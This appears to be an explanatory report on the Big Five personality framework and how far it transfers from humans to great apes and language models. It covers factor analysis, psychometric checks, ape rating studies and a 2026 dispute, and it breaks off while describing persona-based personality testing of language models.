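# The Big Five personality framework applied to animals and AI systems: what transfers and what does not

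## What are the Big Five, and how were they found?

The Big Five are five broad dimensions of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists found them by collecting the words people use to describe one another's character, having many people rate themselves or their acquaintances on those words, and using statistics to work out which words go together. In this tradition, a trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way, on which individuals differ. A Big Five profile consists of five numbers, each placing a person relative to other people on one dimension.

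The Big Five is the most widely used description of human personality, and researchers have also applied it to chimpanzees, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and large language models. Four things might transfer from humans to these subjects: the method of finding dimensions from ratings, the five dimensions themselves, the questionnaires that measure them, and the meaning of a score, or what we can reasonably expect from a high or low scorer. Any of these may transfer without the others, so this report starts with how each works in humans.

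### The five dimensions and their facets

People high in openness seek out new ideas, art and experiences. Conscientious people are organised, hard-working and dependable. Extraverts are outgoing, assertive and energetic, and agreeable people are kind, polite and trusting. People high in neuroticism often feel anxious, sad or irritable. Psychologists divide each dimension into narrower traits called facets. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, a 2017 paper by Soto and John, uses three facets per dimension. Their questionnaire has 60 short phrases that complete the sentence "I am someone who...", and respondents rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Soto and John renamed neuroticism "Negative Emotionality", because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis, and openness "Open-Mindedness", because laypeople took the old name to mean sociability. The older names are still more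 common.

The sample items in this table follow the wording in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an entry in a public library of survey measures.

| Dimension | Facet | Sample item | Mostly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Intellectual curiosity | Is curious about many different things | thinking |
| | Aesthetic sensitivity | Is fascinated by art, music, or literature | feeling |
| | Creative imagination | Is original, comes up with new ideas | thinking |
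| Conscientiousness | Organization | Keeps things neat and tidy | acting |
| | Productiveness | Is persistent, works until the task is finished | acting |
| | Responsibility | Is reliable, can always be counted on | acting |
| Extraversion | Sociability | Is talkative | acting, some feeling |
| | Assertiveness | Is dominant, acts as a leader | acting |
| | Energy level | Shows a lot of enthusiasm | feeling and acting |
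| Agreeableness | Compassion | Is compassionate, has a soft heart | feeling |
| | Respectfulness | Is polite, courteous to others | acting |
| | Trust | Assumes the best about people | thinking |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | Worries a lot | feeling |
| | Depression | Often feels sad | feeling |
| | Emotional volatility | Is moody, has up and down mood swings | feeling |

Soto and John explicitly distinguish feeling, acting and thinking only for the three agreeableness facets. The other twelve entries in the last column are based on the facets' definitions and the wording of their items, and several are debatable. For instance, sociability is defined as a *desire* to engage with others, but its item "is talkative" describes behavior.

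Pytlik Zillig, Hemenover and Dienstbier (2002), in *What Do We Assess When We Assess a Big 5 Trait?*, measured how much of each dimension concerns feeling, acting and thinking. They split the content of all 476 items in four popular questionnaires into percentages of each. The item "is generally trusting", for example, was rated 52% thinking, 37% feeling and 12% acting. Across the questionnaires, neuroticism items were 70% feeling, conscientiousness items were 68% acting and 26% thinking, and extraversion items were 53% acting and 38% feeling, with very little thinking. Openness items leaned towards thinking in every questionnaire, while the mix for agreeableness varied most from one questionnaire to the next. The three main raters were the researchers themselves, and they drew sharper contrasts than the students and outside experts who rated the longest questionnaire, but all the groups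 put the dimensions in much the same order.

So the five dimensions also differ in how easily other people can observe them. An observer can judge conscientiousness largely by watching what somebody does, but neuroticism concerns feelings that others have to infer. Pytlik Zillig and colleagues suggest that acquaintances may rate a person's conscientiousness more accurately than the person does, but that people may be better judges of their own neuroticism and openness.

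### From the dictionary to five factors

The search for the dimensions began with the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people eventually coin words for the differences between them that matter in daily life. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, trace it to Francis Galton, who in 1884 went through many pages of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that it contained a thousand words expressive of character. If the hypothesis is right, a dictionary already lists the traits that matter, in words that speakers coined without a psychological theory in mind. Research that starts from such a list follows the psycholexical approach.

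In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made a thorough count of the words that describe personality. They found 17,953, according to *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2020). Warren Norman later reached 27,000. These lists were too long to use for rating people, so much of the field's early history consists of shortening them. In the 1980s, Lewis Goldberg merged and refined the existing lists into 1,710 adjectives, then cut these to 339 by dropping synonyms and any word that was difficult, slangy, ambiguous or sex-related.

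The other half of the work was statistical. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, a brain-imaging paper, summarizes the history. Raymond Cattell applied factor analysis to people's ratings of their peers and identified 16 factors. Over the next three decades, researchers who tried to replicate his result, using self-descriptions as well as descriptions of others, repeatedly found five. This was an empirical regularity that no independent theory of personality or knowledge of the brain had predicted or explained.

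Some of the regularity may come from the researchers' own choices. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, point out that Allport and Odbert pruned their list by hand and that raters, mostly in the United States, then sorted the remaining words by their own sense of which ones overlapped. To avoid relying on human sorters, Bouguettaya and Stuart converted 2,818 trait adjectives into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words' meanings inside a language model) and had an algorithm group the similar ones. This produced six clusters, which did not resemble the five dimensions. The tightest cluster contained words like "unlovable" and "incompetent".

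This is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it sounds. Such clustering groups words with similar meanings, while a factor can also include opposites such as "talkative" and "quiet". Earlier work by Cutler and Condon, which Bouguettaya and Stuart discuss, recovered conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness from language alone. When Bouguettaya and Stuart compared the Big Five with the clusters on a million Reddit comments, the Big Five distinguished the communities much better. Most likely, the five dimensions describe how people rate people, and word meanings capture only part of that.

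### A small factor analysis

Factor analysis is the step that turns ratings into dimensions, and six adjectives are enough to see it work. Suppose several hundred people rate themselves on *talkative*, *outgoing*, *quiet*, *tidy*, *reliable* and *careless*. For every pair of adjectives, a researcher computes the correlation across people, which runs from −1 to 1. These numbers are invented, and cleaner than real ones:

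| | talkative | outgoing | quiet | tidy | reliable | careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkative | 1 | | | | | |
| outgoing | .72 | 1 | | | | |
| quiet | −.56 | −.63 | 1 | | | |
| tidy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | |
| reliable | 0 | 0 | 0 | .56 | 1 | |
| careless | 0 | 0 | 0 | −.42 | −.48 | 1 |

People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and to deny being quiet. Whether they are tidy is another matter entirely. Factor analysis explains such a pattern by supposing that a few unobserved variables, the factors, lie behind the ratings. The loading of an item is the strength of its tie to a factor. If a single factor accounts for the first three adjectives, then the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings:

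- talkative × outgoing = .72
- talkative × quiet = −.56
- outgoing × quiet = −.63

Multiplying the first line by the second and dividing by the third gives the square of talkative's loading: .72 × (−.56) ÷ (−.63) = .64. Talkative's loading is therefore .80, which makes outgoing's .90 and quiet's −.70. The same arithmetic gives .70 for tidy, .80 for reliable and −.60 for careless. Two factors and six loadings reproduce all 15 correlations. The .64 also means that 64% of the variation in how talkative people call themselves is associated with the factor, and the rest is specific to that word or is noise.

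Researchers name each factor themselves, choosing a label such as "extraversion" after looking at which words have high loadings. With real data, they also have to make some choices that the toy example avoids. Correlations between the blocks are never exactly zero, so researchers *rotate* the factors, choosing from many mathematically equivalent solutions one in which each item loads mainly on a single factor. They must also decide how many factors to keep. When 310 American and Australian students rated themselves on Goldberg's 1,710 adjectives, the first analyses pointed to as many as seven factors, according to Karl and Fischer, although most later work has used the solutions with five or six.

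Modern questionnaires fit the five dimensions more cleanly because their makers select items that do so. In the sample of 1,000 adults that Soto and John used to build the BFI-2, each of the 60 items loaded most strongly on its intended dimension, with an average loading of .60.

### How psychologists judge a questionnaire

"Is talkative" is a forward-keyed item, since agreeing with it indicates more extraversion. Agreeing with "Tends to be quiet" indicates less, so that item is reverse-keyed, and the scorer flips the answer (a 5 becomes a 1) before adding it up. Mixing both kinds protects against response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of an item's content. If someone marks every item one step too high, the extra points cancel on a BFI-2 dimension, which has six items of each kind. On the openness scale of the original Big Five Inventory, which had eight forward-keyed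 items and only two reverse-keyed ones, the same habit raises the average by 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale.

Internal consistency is how far the items of one scale move together. Its usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is, in its standardised form,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

After the scorer reverses the ratings for *quiet*, the three extraversion adjectives correlate at .72, .56 and .63, which average .64 and give an alpha of .84. If the scorer forgets to reverse them, alpha drops below zero. The BFI-2's dimension scales reached alphas between .83 and .91 in the sample used to build it, and its four-item facet scales averaged .76. A high alpha doesn't make a scale good on its own, since twelve paraphrases of a single question would also have a very high alpha. Soto and John warn that narrow scales are internally consistent but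 predict little if they are too narrow.

To compare factors from two groups, researchers use Tucker's congruence. Write xᵢ for the loading of item *i* in one group and yᵢ for its loading in the other. Then

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²).

The result is 1 when one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other. Suppose a second group rates the same six adjectives, and the extraversion factor there has loadings of .70, .50, −.60, .30, .10 and −.20, so it now slightly reflects tidiness too. The congruence with the original factor is 1.43 ÷ 1.55, or .92. A value from .85 to .94 is usually taken to mean fair similarity, and at .95 or above the two factors count as the same. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, found one empirical study behind each of those two thresholds and describe most proposed cut-offs as rules of thumb.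 They also warn that identical factors can yield an extremely low coefficient if an analyst flips the reverse-keyed items in only one group.

Validity is separate from consistency. A test has content validity if its items are a fair and applicable sample of what its makers set out to measure. An extraversion scale made up only of questions about parties would have low content validity because it leaves out assertiveness and energy, and its validity would be even lower in a place where nobody holds parties. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour outside the test. Among the Big Five, conscientiousness has the strongest reputation for predictive validity, as a predictor of school achievement and job performance.

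Measurement invariance is the condition for comparing scores between groups. If Y is the answer to an item, X the level of the trait and S the group, then invariance holds when

f(Y | X = x) = f(Y | X = x, S = s) for every x and s.

This condition means that, among people with the same level of the trait, knowing someone's group does not help predict their answer. The item "leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" would break the condition if one group were soldiers under daily inspection, because even the untidy ones keep their lockers straight. The condition can also fail when congruence is high. Loadings can follow the same pattern in two groups while one group answers half a point higher at every level of the trait, which makes comparing their averages misleading.

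### Differences between people, and the single person

The Big Five factors come from correlations *across* people. If everybody were equally talkative and outgoing, there would be nothing to correlate and no extraversion factor to find, even though each person would still talk. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that a factor can be read as a cause of the differences between people's scores, but that this reading "does not apply to the level of the individual person". Explaining how one person's answers or actions come about requires a model of the processes inside that person.

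A pattern across people can be the opposite of the pattern within one person. For example, fast typists may well make fewer errors than slow ones because they are more practised, but any single typist who speeds up makes more errors.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that if such a variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited the objection with showing how strong these models' assumptions are. *The Big Five Personality Traits Are Composites Rather Than Common Causes*, a preprint, goes further and rejects the causal reading. It argues that no five biological, environmental or mental entities correspond to the Big Five, that many items overlap in meaning, and that items affect one another directly, as when a person who worries a lot becomes tense. On that view, an extraversion score is like a price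 index, a useful sum that does not cause the prices it summarizes. The dispute bears on every attempt to find the five factors somewhere new, because finding them shows that the same characteristics go together there as in people, but not why they do.

### What remains in dispute among humans

Völkel and colleagues call the five dimensions relatively robust across cultures, while noting some controversy. Bouguettaya and Stuart are more doubtful. They cite 2019 work by Laajaj and colleagues that questions whether the structure is stable outside the West, and they mention that extraversion tends to overlap with agreeableness in cross-cultural research. Test scores alone would not reveal such a failure, because the scoring key adds the same items into five totals however those items correlate. Only a new factor analysis can show whether the totals measure anything in that population.

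Some rival models use a different number of factors. The best known is HEXACO, which adds a sixth, Honesty-Humility, that contrasts sincerity, fairness and modesty with deceit and greed. Karl and Fischer keep five because five is simpler and because the sixth tends to split off from a broader agreeableness factor. The choice is partly about how finely to divide traits, but it also affects how people score. If honesty and warmth share a dimension, someone who is warm but dishonest can get a middling score on it.

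The words people use to describe personality also change over time. Karl and Fischer had 317 students name the terms they would use for people high or low on each dimension. The students' 671 terms overlapped by only about 20% with 405 clear markers from the older adjective research, and the overlap was lowest for agreeableness and neuroticism.

Soto and John describe a trade-off in prediction, in which a broad trait is relevant to many outcomes, while a narrow one predicts closely matched outcomes more accurately. A single act is about as narrow as an outcome can get. If a trait score correlates at .30 with any one act, roughly the level that critics of trait psychology have complained about since the 1960s, it accounts for only 9% of the variation in that act. But if 20 such acts are averaged, and the trait is all they have in common, the correlation with the average rises to about .81,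 because the accidents of each occasion cancel out. Calling somebody conscientious is a claim about their behaviour over the long run, so testing it requires many occasions.

### The six marks of a trait

Psychology has no single agreed definition of personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, collect six characteristics that many frameworks share:

1. A trait is internal. It lies in the individual's own dispositions, which environment and experience also shape, and observers have to infer it.
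2. It is relatively stable over time and changes slowly.
3. It is consistent across situations, even if its expression varies. A sociable person is sociable at work and on holiday, perhaps in different ways.
4. It differs between individuals.
5. It is relevant to behaviour: it influences what the individual does and helps to predict it.
6. It is a fair summary of that behaviour, in terms that suit the individual it describes.

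Humans meet these conditions to varying degrees. The list also contains a tension, since, as Pytlik Zillig and colleagues mention, psychologists disagree about whether one construct can both describe and explain behaviour. "She talks a lot because she is extraverted" explains nothing if "extraverted" just means that she talks a lot. The statement is informative only if the trait predicts something that wasn't used to score it, such as how she will behave in a new job.

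### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network processes passages from an enormous collection of writing. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write something new, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

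After this stage, a network will continue any text, including a recipe, a quarrel, or a stranger's half-finished personality questionnaire. Post-training is the later training that turns it into an assistant with a certain manner. People or other models write and grade sample replies, and the developer adjusts the network's parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Much of a commercial model's politeness and caution comes from its developer's decisions during post-training.

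After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The prompt changes from one use to the next. It is all the text the model receives before it replies, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. A prompt can also assign a persona, a character for the model to play. One line about being a shy librarian may be enough to change the tone of everything that follows. To give a model a Big Five test, researchers typically put the items in the prompt, ask for a number from 1 to 5 for each, and add up the replies with the scoring key that psychologists wrote for people.

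## Do the Big Five describe other animals?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied the personalities of chimpanzees and other apes by having the people who look after them fill in a questionnaire about each animal. These studies are the oldest tests of the Big Five outside our own species.

For *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, King and Figueredo (1997) had keepers, volunteers and researchers rate 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. In *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire*, Alexander Weiss (2017), who was a doctoral student of both men and has led much of the later research, recounts how James King chose the adjectives. King took 41 from Goldberg's work on the human Big Five and two ("clumsy" and "autistic") from descriptions of chimpanzee behaviour. He wanted words for both ends of every dimension,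 but found none for low openness because a word like "unimaginative" is hard to apply to an ape.

Each adjective came with one to three sentences that tied it to chimpanzee behavior, the only evidence a rater has. For example, a "fearful" chimpanzee overreacts to threats by screaming, grimacing or running away.

The raters agreed reasonably well, and the adjectives correlated in the same way at different zoos. Factor analysis produced six factors, five of which resembled the human ones. King and Figueredo called the sixth and largest factor Dominance because it concerned competitive prowess. It drew adjectives from several human dimensions, and fearful chimpanzees scored low on it.

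In chimpanzees, nine adjectives, including "lazy", had their highest loading on a different factor than in humans. In human data, "lazy" marks low conscientiousness because it describes someone who neglects work in favour of play. Chimpanzees have no work to neglect, and King and Figueredo suggested that raters had used the word for animals that didn't move much, which would explain why it fell at the low end of extraversion. In *Personality in Bonobos*, Weiss, Staes and colleagues (2015) found "lazy" at the low end of openness, opposite "active" and "playful". The word therefore falls on a different dimension in each of the three species, even though humans did all the rating.

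### What later studies kept and lost

King, Weiss and Kay Farmer next studied 74 other zoo chimpanzees and 43 in a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. They used Procrustes rotation, which aligns one sample's factors as closely as possible with another's, and then measured their congruence. Dominance, Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness matched the original factors, but Neuroticism and Openness did not. Weiss (2026) reports in *On Great Ape Personality Structure* that two later studies had the same result. Because the rotation favors a match, these failures deserve some weight.

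The questionnaire may have caused the problem, because so many adjectives had gone into Dominance that only three were left for Neuroticism and two for Openness. Weiss and King therefore added items such as "anxious", "vulnerable" and "curious", which resulted in the 54-item Hominoid Personality Questionnaire. Weiss reports that this partly solved the problem in chimpanzees.

Researchers' expectations also affect how many factors they report. In *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014) analysed ratings of 174 chimpanzees on the original 43 adjectives. They found four factors larger than random data would produce, but extracted five, partly because human studies consistently find five.

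Other great apes depart further from the human pattern:

| Species | Factors | Human dimensions with no clear factor of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (1997 study) | Dominance, Extraversion, Conscientiousness, Agreeableness, Neuroticism, Openness | none |
| Orangutan | Extraversion, Dominance, Neuroticism, Agreeableness, Intellect | openness and conscientiousness, which partly merge in Intellect |
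| Bonobo | Assertiveness, Conscientiousness, Openness, Attentiveness, Agreeableness, Extraversion | neuroticism |
| Mountain gorilla | Dominance, Openness, Sociability, Proto-Agreeableness | neuroticism, and probably conscientiousness |

Bonobos differ in how anxious they are, but their fearfulness doesn't vary separately enough from assertiveness to form its own dimension. Weiss and colleagues obtained ratings of 154 bonobos, about 80% of the captive population in Europe and the United States, on the longer questionnaire. "Anxious", "timid" and "fearful" all had loadings between −.75 and −.81 on Assertiveness, which means that more fearful bonobos tend to be less assertive. A shortage of items cannot explain this result, because the questionnaire has ten adjectives for neuroticism.

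Dominance, meaning a tendency to strive for status rather than an animal's current rank, shows the opposite pattern: it is prominent in apes and minor in people. *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) reports that it is the first factor in every great ape except the orangutan, where it comes second, while in humans it is usually part of extraversion. Weiss gave the ape questionnaire to people and reported no human Dominance factor (*Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny*, 2022), which is good evidence that the difference lies in the species and not in the choice of adjectives. Why humans differ is more speculative. Altschul discusses the theory that our ancestors lived for a long time in egalitarian groups, which shunned, exiled or killed anyone who tried to dominate the rest.

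### Are the ratings about the animals?

Raters could agree and still be wrong. If all keepers believe that bold animals are also bullies, their ratings of boldness and bullying will be correlated regardless of how the animals behave. Uher and Asendorpf (2008) discuss this objection in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*.

Agreement between raters is therefore only a first check, and for single adjectives it is often low. In the first round of bonobo ratings, the average reliability of one person's rating was .34, where 1 is perfect. Averaging several people's ratings raises reliability, just as adding items to a scale does. Four raters with a reliability of .34 each would reach .67 together, according to the formula for alpha.

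A 2012 study of chimpanzees and orangutans tested more directly the objection that the personality factors come from the raters' habits. The researchers removed the differences between the animals from the ratings and analysed what remained, which reflects those habits. If the habits had created the factors, the same factors should have appeared, but different ones did.

The better check is to compare personality ratings with behaviour that somebody else recorded. In *Personality dimensions and their behavioral correlates in wild virunga mountain gorillas*, Eckardt, Steklis and colleagues (2014) did this for 116 wild gorillas in Rwanda, using long-term field records. Gorillas rated high in Dominance dominated others, and those rated high in Openness spent more time playing. Sociability ratings correlated with how often a gorilla approached others, and Proto-Agreeableness ratings with how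 often it intervened in fights within the group.

Altschul, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Chimpanzee intellect*, tested persistence by giving 19 chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo access to a touchscreen, where choosing the right one of two patterns earned food. The chimpanzees could approach or leave the screen freely. Keepers and researchers had rated them three years earlier, so their performance cannot have influenced the ratings. The eleven that took part had higher Conscientiousness ratings than the eight that never did. Among the eleven, those rated more conscientious were about 16 times less likely to drop out.

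That estimate is very rough because there were so few animals, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 90. The conscientious chimpanzees also chose more accurately, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for practice. Similarly, conscientious human students do better without necessarily being cleverer. In a second experiment, where the chimpanzees matched photographs, Openness predicted engagement, but Conscientiousness did not clearly do so. Chimpanzees high in Openness also tended to keep using a screen that gave no food.

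Stability over time is one mark of a trait, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees*, Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues (2020) obtained new ratings of 50 chimpanzees after about ten years. The animals' ranking on Dominance had stayed much the same, but their rankings on the other five factors were only poorly to moderately stable. Some of the change may be due to growing up, since nearly half the animals were not yet adults at the first rating, or to different raters, since only four took part in both rounds.

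### Starting from the animal

A questionnaire that begins with adjectives used to describe people can miss traits that people don't have. Researchers can instead work from the bottom up, beginning with what the species does. But if they use only this approach, two species can end up with different lists of traits, which makes them hard to compare.

In *Developing a Comprehensive and Comparative Questionnaire for Measuring Personality in Chimpanzees* (2013), Freeman, Brosnan and colleagues combined the two approaches. They started with 55 items from existing primate questionnaires. Five people with years of daily experience with captive chimpanzees then listed the traits they considered most relevant, which added 26 new terms. The researchers compared the list with published catalogues of chimpanzee behaviour and added the only two missing traits, "sexual" and "self-caring". They cut the resulting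 83 items to 41, and 17 staff members rated 99 chimpanzees.

Statistical criteria suggested four to six factors. Freeman and colleagues kept six, on the advice of three experts who knew the animals, and described the last one, Methodical, as provisional. The traits that make up human neuroticism were split between two factors. "Fearful" and "anxious" marked low Dominance, while "irritable" and "moody" joined "deceptive" and "impulsive" in a factor called Reactivity/Undependability. Openness was recognisable, with "curious" and "inventive" among its items, but its highest-loading item was "human oriented", which would make little sense in a questionnaire for people.

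Observers who did none of the rating had recorded the behaviour of 60 of these chimpanzees two years earlier. According to Rawlings and colleagues' summary, chimpanzees rated higher on Dominance showed more aggression and display, and those rated higher on Extraversion played more. Those rated higher on Openness also played more, but they showed more submissive behaviour and groomed less, which one would not guess from the human trait.

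Some researchers use behavioural tests instead of adjectives. In *Consistent inter‐individual differences in common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, Šlipogor, Gunhold‐de Oliveira and colleagues (2016) tested 21 of these small monkeys one at a time with an unfamiliar food, a spiky plastic ball, a model snake, or mealworms beside something that looked dangerous. They repeated the tests two weeks later to see which reactions were consistent. The results showed four components: boldness while foraging, boldness towards predators, stress and activity, and exploration. Nothing like agreeableness appeared, but the monkeys were tested alone, so they had no chance to show it. Behavioural tests avoid the ambiguity of words, but they can only find dimensions that the chosen situations bring out.

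The two kinds of method sometimes give similar results. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Jana Uher studied brown capuchin monkeys using items based on observed behaviour and found five factors very similar to those from an independent sample rated on the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire.

### The dispute of 2026

In *The Human Five Factor Personality Model Is Not Appropriate for Describing Great Ape Personality* (2026), Minkov argues that neither the whole model nor any of its dimensions suits apes. One of his reasons is that human openness includes a taste for art and an interest in ideas, and conscientiousness includes dutifulness and deliberation, but nobody has convincingly detected these facets in animals.

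To compare the structure of personality in humans and apes, Minkov counted how many adjectives had their highest loading on the same factor in both. The share was just under half at best and often about a third. The structure also differed between ape species and between studies of the same species. He proposes instead comparing single, simple facets that have rough equivalents in all the great apes. Some of these facets have precursors even in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

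Weiss replied in November 2026 that the count was invalid, objecting in part to how Minkov treated individual items. Minkov took "cool" as a sign of low extraversion because in people it can mean aloof. The ape questionnaire defines it as calm and unaffected by emotion, so it belongs to low neuroticism, where it loaded in chimpanzees and orangutans. For "bullying", Minkov reported no overlap across four chimpanzee studies, two of which had not included the word. Weiss cites four more studies that Minkov left out. In three of them, "bullying" loaded on Dominance, and Weiss puts the overlap at 57% to 86%, depending on how one treats two doubtful cases.

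Weiss also objects to the counting method because it assigns each adjective to a single factor, although even the best human questionnaires have items that load on two. An adjective with loadings of .50 and .48 can switch factors between samples when its loadings have barely changed. Congruence uses all the loadings, and on that measure "aggressive" scored .96 or .97 in every chimpanzee comparison Weiss cites, and "bullying" scored between .89 and .98.

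Weiss is right on these points, and the errors make Minkov's percentages a poor guide to how well chimpanzee studies agree with each other. Weiss also has the stronger case in a dispute over *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* (Weiss, Wilson and colleagues, 2017), a study of 128 wild chimpanzees. Minkov suggested that "depressed" and "erratic" were missing from its questionnaire because they describe the effects of captivity. Weiss, a co-author, says the team dropped them along with 28 other items to save the raters' time.

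His broader defence is that Minkov attacked a claim nobody had made, because comparative psychologists never said that ape factors were identical to human ones. This is less convincing, because some of them did make strong claims of similarity for Minkov to criticise. King and Figueredo qualified their conclusions, as their discussion of "lazy" shows, but they also reported "profound similarities" in personality structure in their abstract. Rawlings and colleagues call their chimpanzee factors "largely comparable with the human Big Five".

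The factor called Conscientiousness differs between people, chimpanzees and bonobos. When Weiss gave the ape questionnaire to people, ten adjectives formed a factor that matched standard measures of conscientiousness, and seven of the ten also mark it in chimpanzees. This overlap is substantial, and the touchscreen results support it. But the chimpanzee factor also includes "irritable", "jealous", "defiant", "impulsive" and "predictable", which belong to other factors in people. Reading a bonobo's Conscientiousness score like a person's would be badly misleading, because the bonobo factor is mostly about not being aggressive. Its largest loadings are for "bullying", "aggressive" and "stingy", all negative, while "disorganized" and "distractible", which sound much more like human conscientiousness, are on Attentiveness.

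Weiss compares a personality label shared across species to the word "forelimb", which covers mammals' arms, wings and flippers without implying that they are the same. He calls the labels hypotheses. This is a sensible way to use them, but anatomists can use bones and embryos to show that an arm and a flipper have a common origin, and personality researchers have much less evidence. They also sometimes disagree about which label fits. Rawlings and colleagues match Freeman's Reactivity/Undependability factor to human neuroticism, while Weiss says it is most similar to chimpanzee Conscientiousness.

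Minkov is right that the human model as a whole does not fit the great apes, which Weiss does not dispute, and that a familiar label can cover unfamiliar traits. But several of the model's individual dimensions recur across chimpanzee samples and predict behaviour, so he has not shown that they are useless. His own proposal would avoid arguments about which facets belong together, but not the problem with "lazy", since a single word can change its meaning between species as easily as a broad factor can.

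### What the animal research sets as a standard

The ape studies have some advantages that any other application of the Big Five would need to match or replace. The raters are outsiders who know their subjects well. In the first round of bonobo ratings, they had known the animals for almost six years on average. The animals don't know that anyone is rating them, so they cannot try to make a good impression. Researchers can also check the ratings against behaviour recorded by different people at a different time, as they did in Rwanda and Edinburgh.

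There is also reason to expect humans and chimpanzees to have similar personalities, because they had a common ancestor about six million years ago and related species often inherit similar behaviour with similar biology behind it. Weiss does not assume this for any particular trait, but looks for independent evidence. In chimpanzees, as in people, older individuals tend to be more agreeable and conscientious and less open. A study of 128 chimpanzees found that Dominance and apparent well-being had the same genetic influences, and later studies of human twins and siblings also found shared genetic influences on personality and well-being.

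Ancestry can also be evidence against treating similar traits as the same. Something like conscientiousness appears in African apes and some South American monkeys, but not in the African and Asian monkeys that researchers have studied, so Weiss concludes that it evolved more than once. If so, the similarity is more like that between bird and butterfly wings, which do the same job but evolved separately. The questionnaires themselves are also more doubtful for species less closely related to humans. An adapted human scale did not produce the Big Five in spotted hyenas, and Weiss considers it foolhardy to use his own questionnaire unmodified on species outside the group that contains monkeys, apes and tarsiers.

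Finally, these researchers have changed the list of dimensions. They added Dominance for chimpanzees and reported no Neuroticism factor for bonobos or mountain gorillas, although the scoring key of a human questionnaire would have given every animal a neuroticism score. Weiss calls the bonobo factor Assertiveness because bonobo society is less strictly ranked than chimpanzee society, but says he would rename it if it proved to involve the same behaviour and genes as chimpanzee Dominance.

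## What is the evidence that language models have Big Five traits?

Psychologists found the Big Five in the words people use to describe one another, and language models learn from billions of words that people have written. This is the main reason to expect the framework to fit language models. Researchers studying apes could cite common ancestry with humans, but a model's only link to humans is the text it learns from.

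Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Psychometrics* that training text contains "sediments" of the personalities, values and biases of the many people who wrote it. They say that a model trained on this text will "inadvertently yet inevitably" acquire psychological traits, metaphorically speaking, and that each model will have its own profile, which may affect whatever it writes.

With enough text, training can capture which feelings, habits and opinions go together in people, which is roughly what factor analysis extracts from ratings. For example, people who write that they are dreading a party are more likely to write about leaving early than about dancing on a table, and a network that reflects this pattern predicts text better. The inference that each model therefore has one profile is weaker. Some of the people who wrote the training text were anxious and others calm,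 and a model that can continue all of their writing need not resemble any of them. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that several of their assumptions are untested. One test they suggest is to compare models that differ only in their training text.

In their own demonstration, they gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to several relatives of BERT, an early language model. The six models tested in English had similar profiles, with high extraversion and agreeableness and low neuroticism. One multilingual model scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German, which could be due to the training text or the translation of the items.

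In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) turned the items of a Big Five test into sentences with a gap, such as "I am ___ the life of the party". They recorded which adverb, from "never" to "always", BERT and GPT-2 gave the highest probability. All the scores fell within 26 percentile points of the human median. When they put people's self-descriptions before the test, the model's scores correlated with those people's own scores at up to .48. In the same year, Miotto and colleagues gave a HEXACO questionnaire to OpenAI's Davinci model, according to *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*.

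### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

A model can score high on agreeableness even if its answers to the individual items are inconsistent with each other, so a score alone doesn't show that the test works. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied to language models the checks that psychologists use on human tests. Their study is the most thorough case for Big Five traits in language models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. It covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. The newest is GPT-4o, from 2024.

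The checks rely on correlations across respondents, so they cannot be run on a single set of answers from one model. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had each model answer in the role of many different people. Each prompt included a short biography, such as that of an animal-shelter worker who loves mushroom ravioli, and an instruction to respond in a way that matched it. After that came an introductory phrase ("Thinking about the statement"), one questionnaire item and an answer scale. There were 50 biographies, 5 introductory phrases and 5 wordings of the scale, which gives 1,250 combinations. The researchers treated each combination as one respondent and gave it every test.

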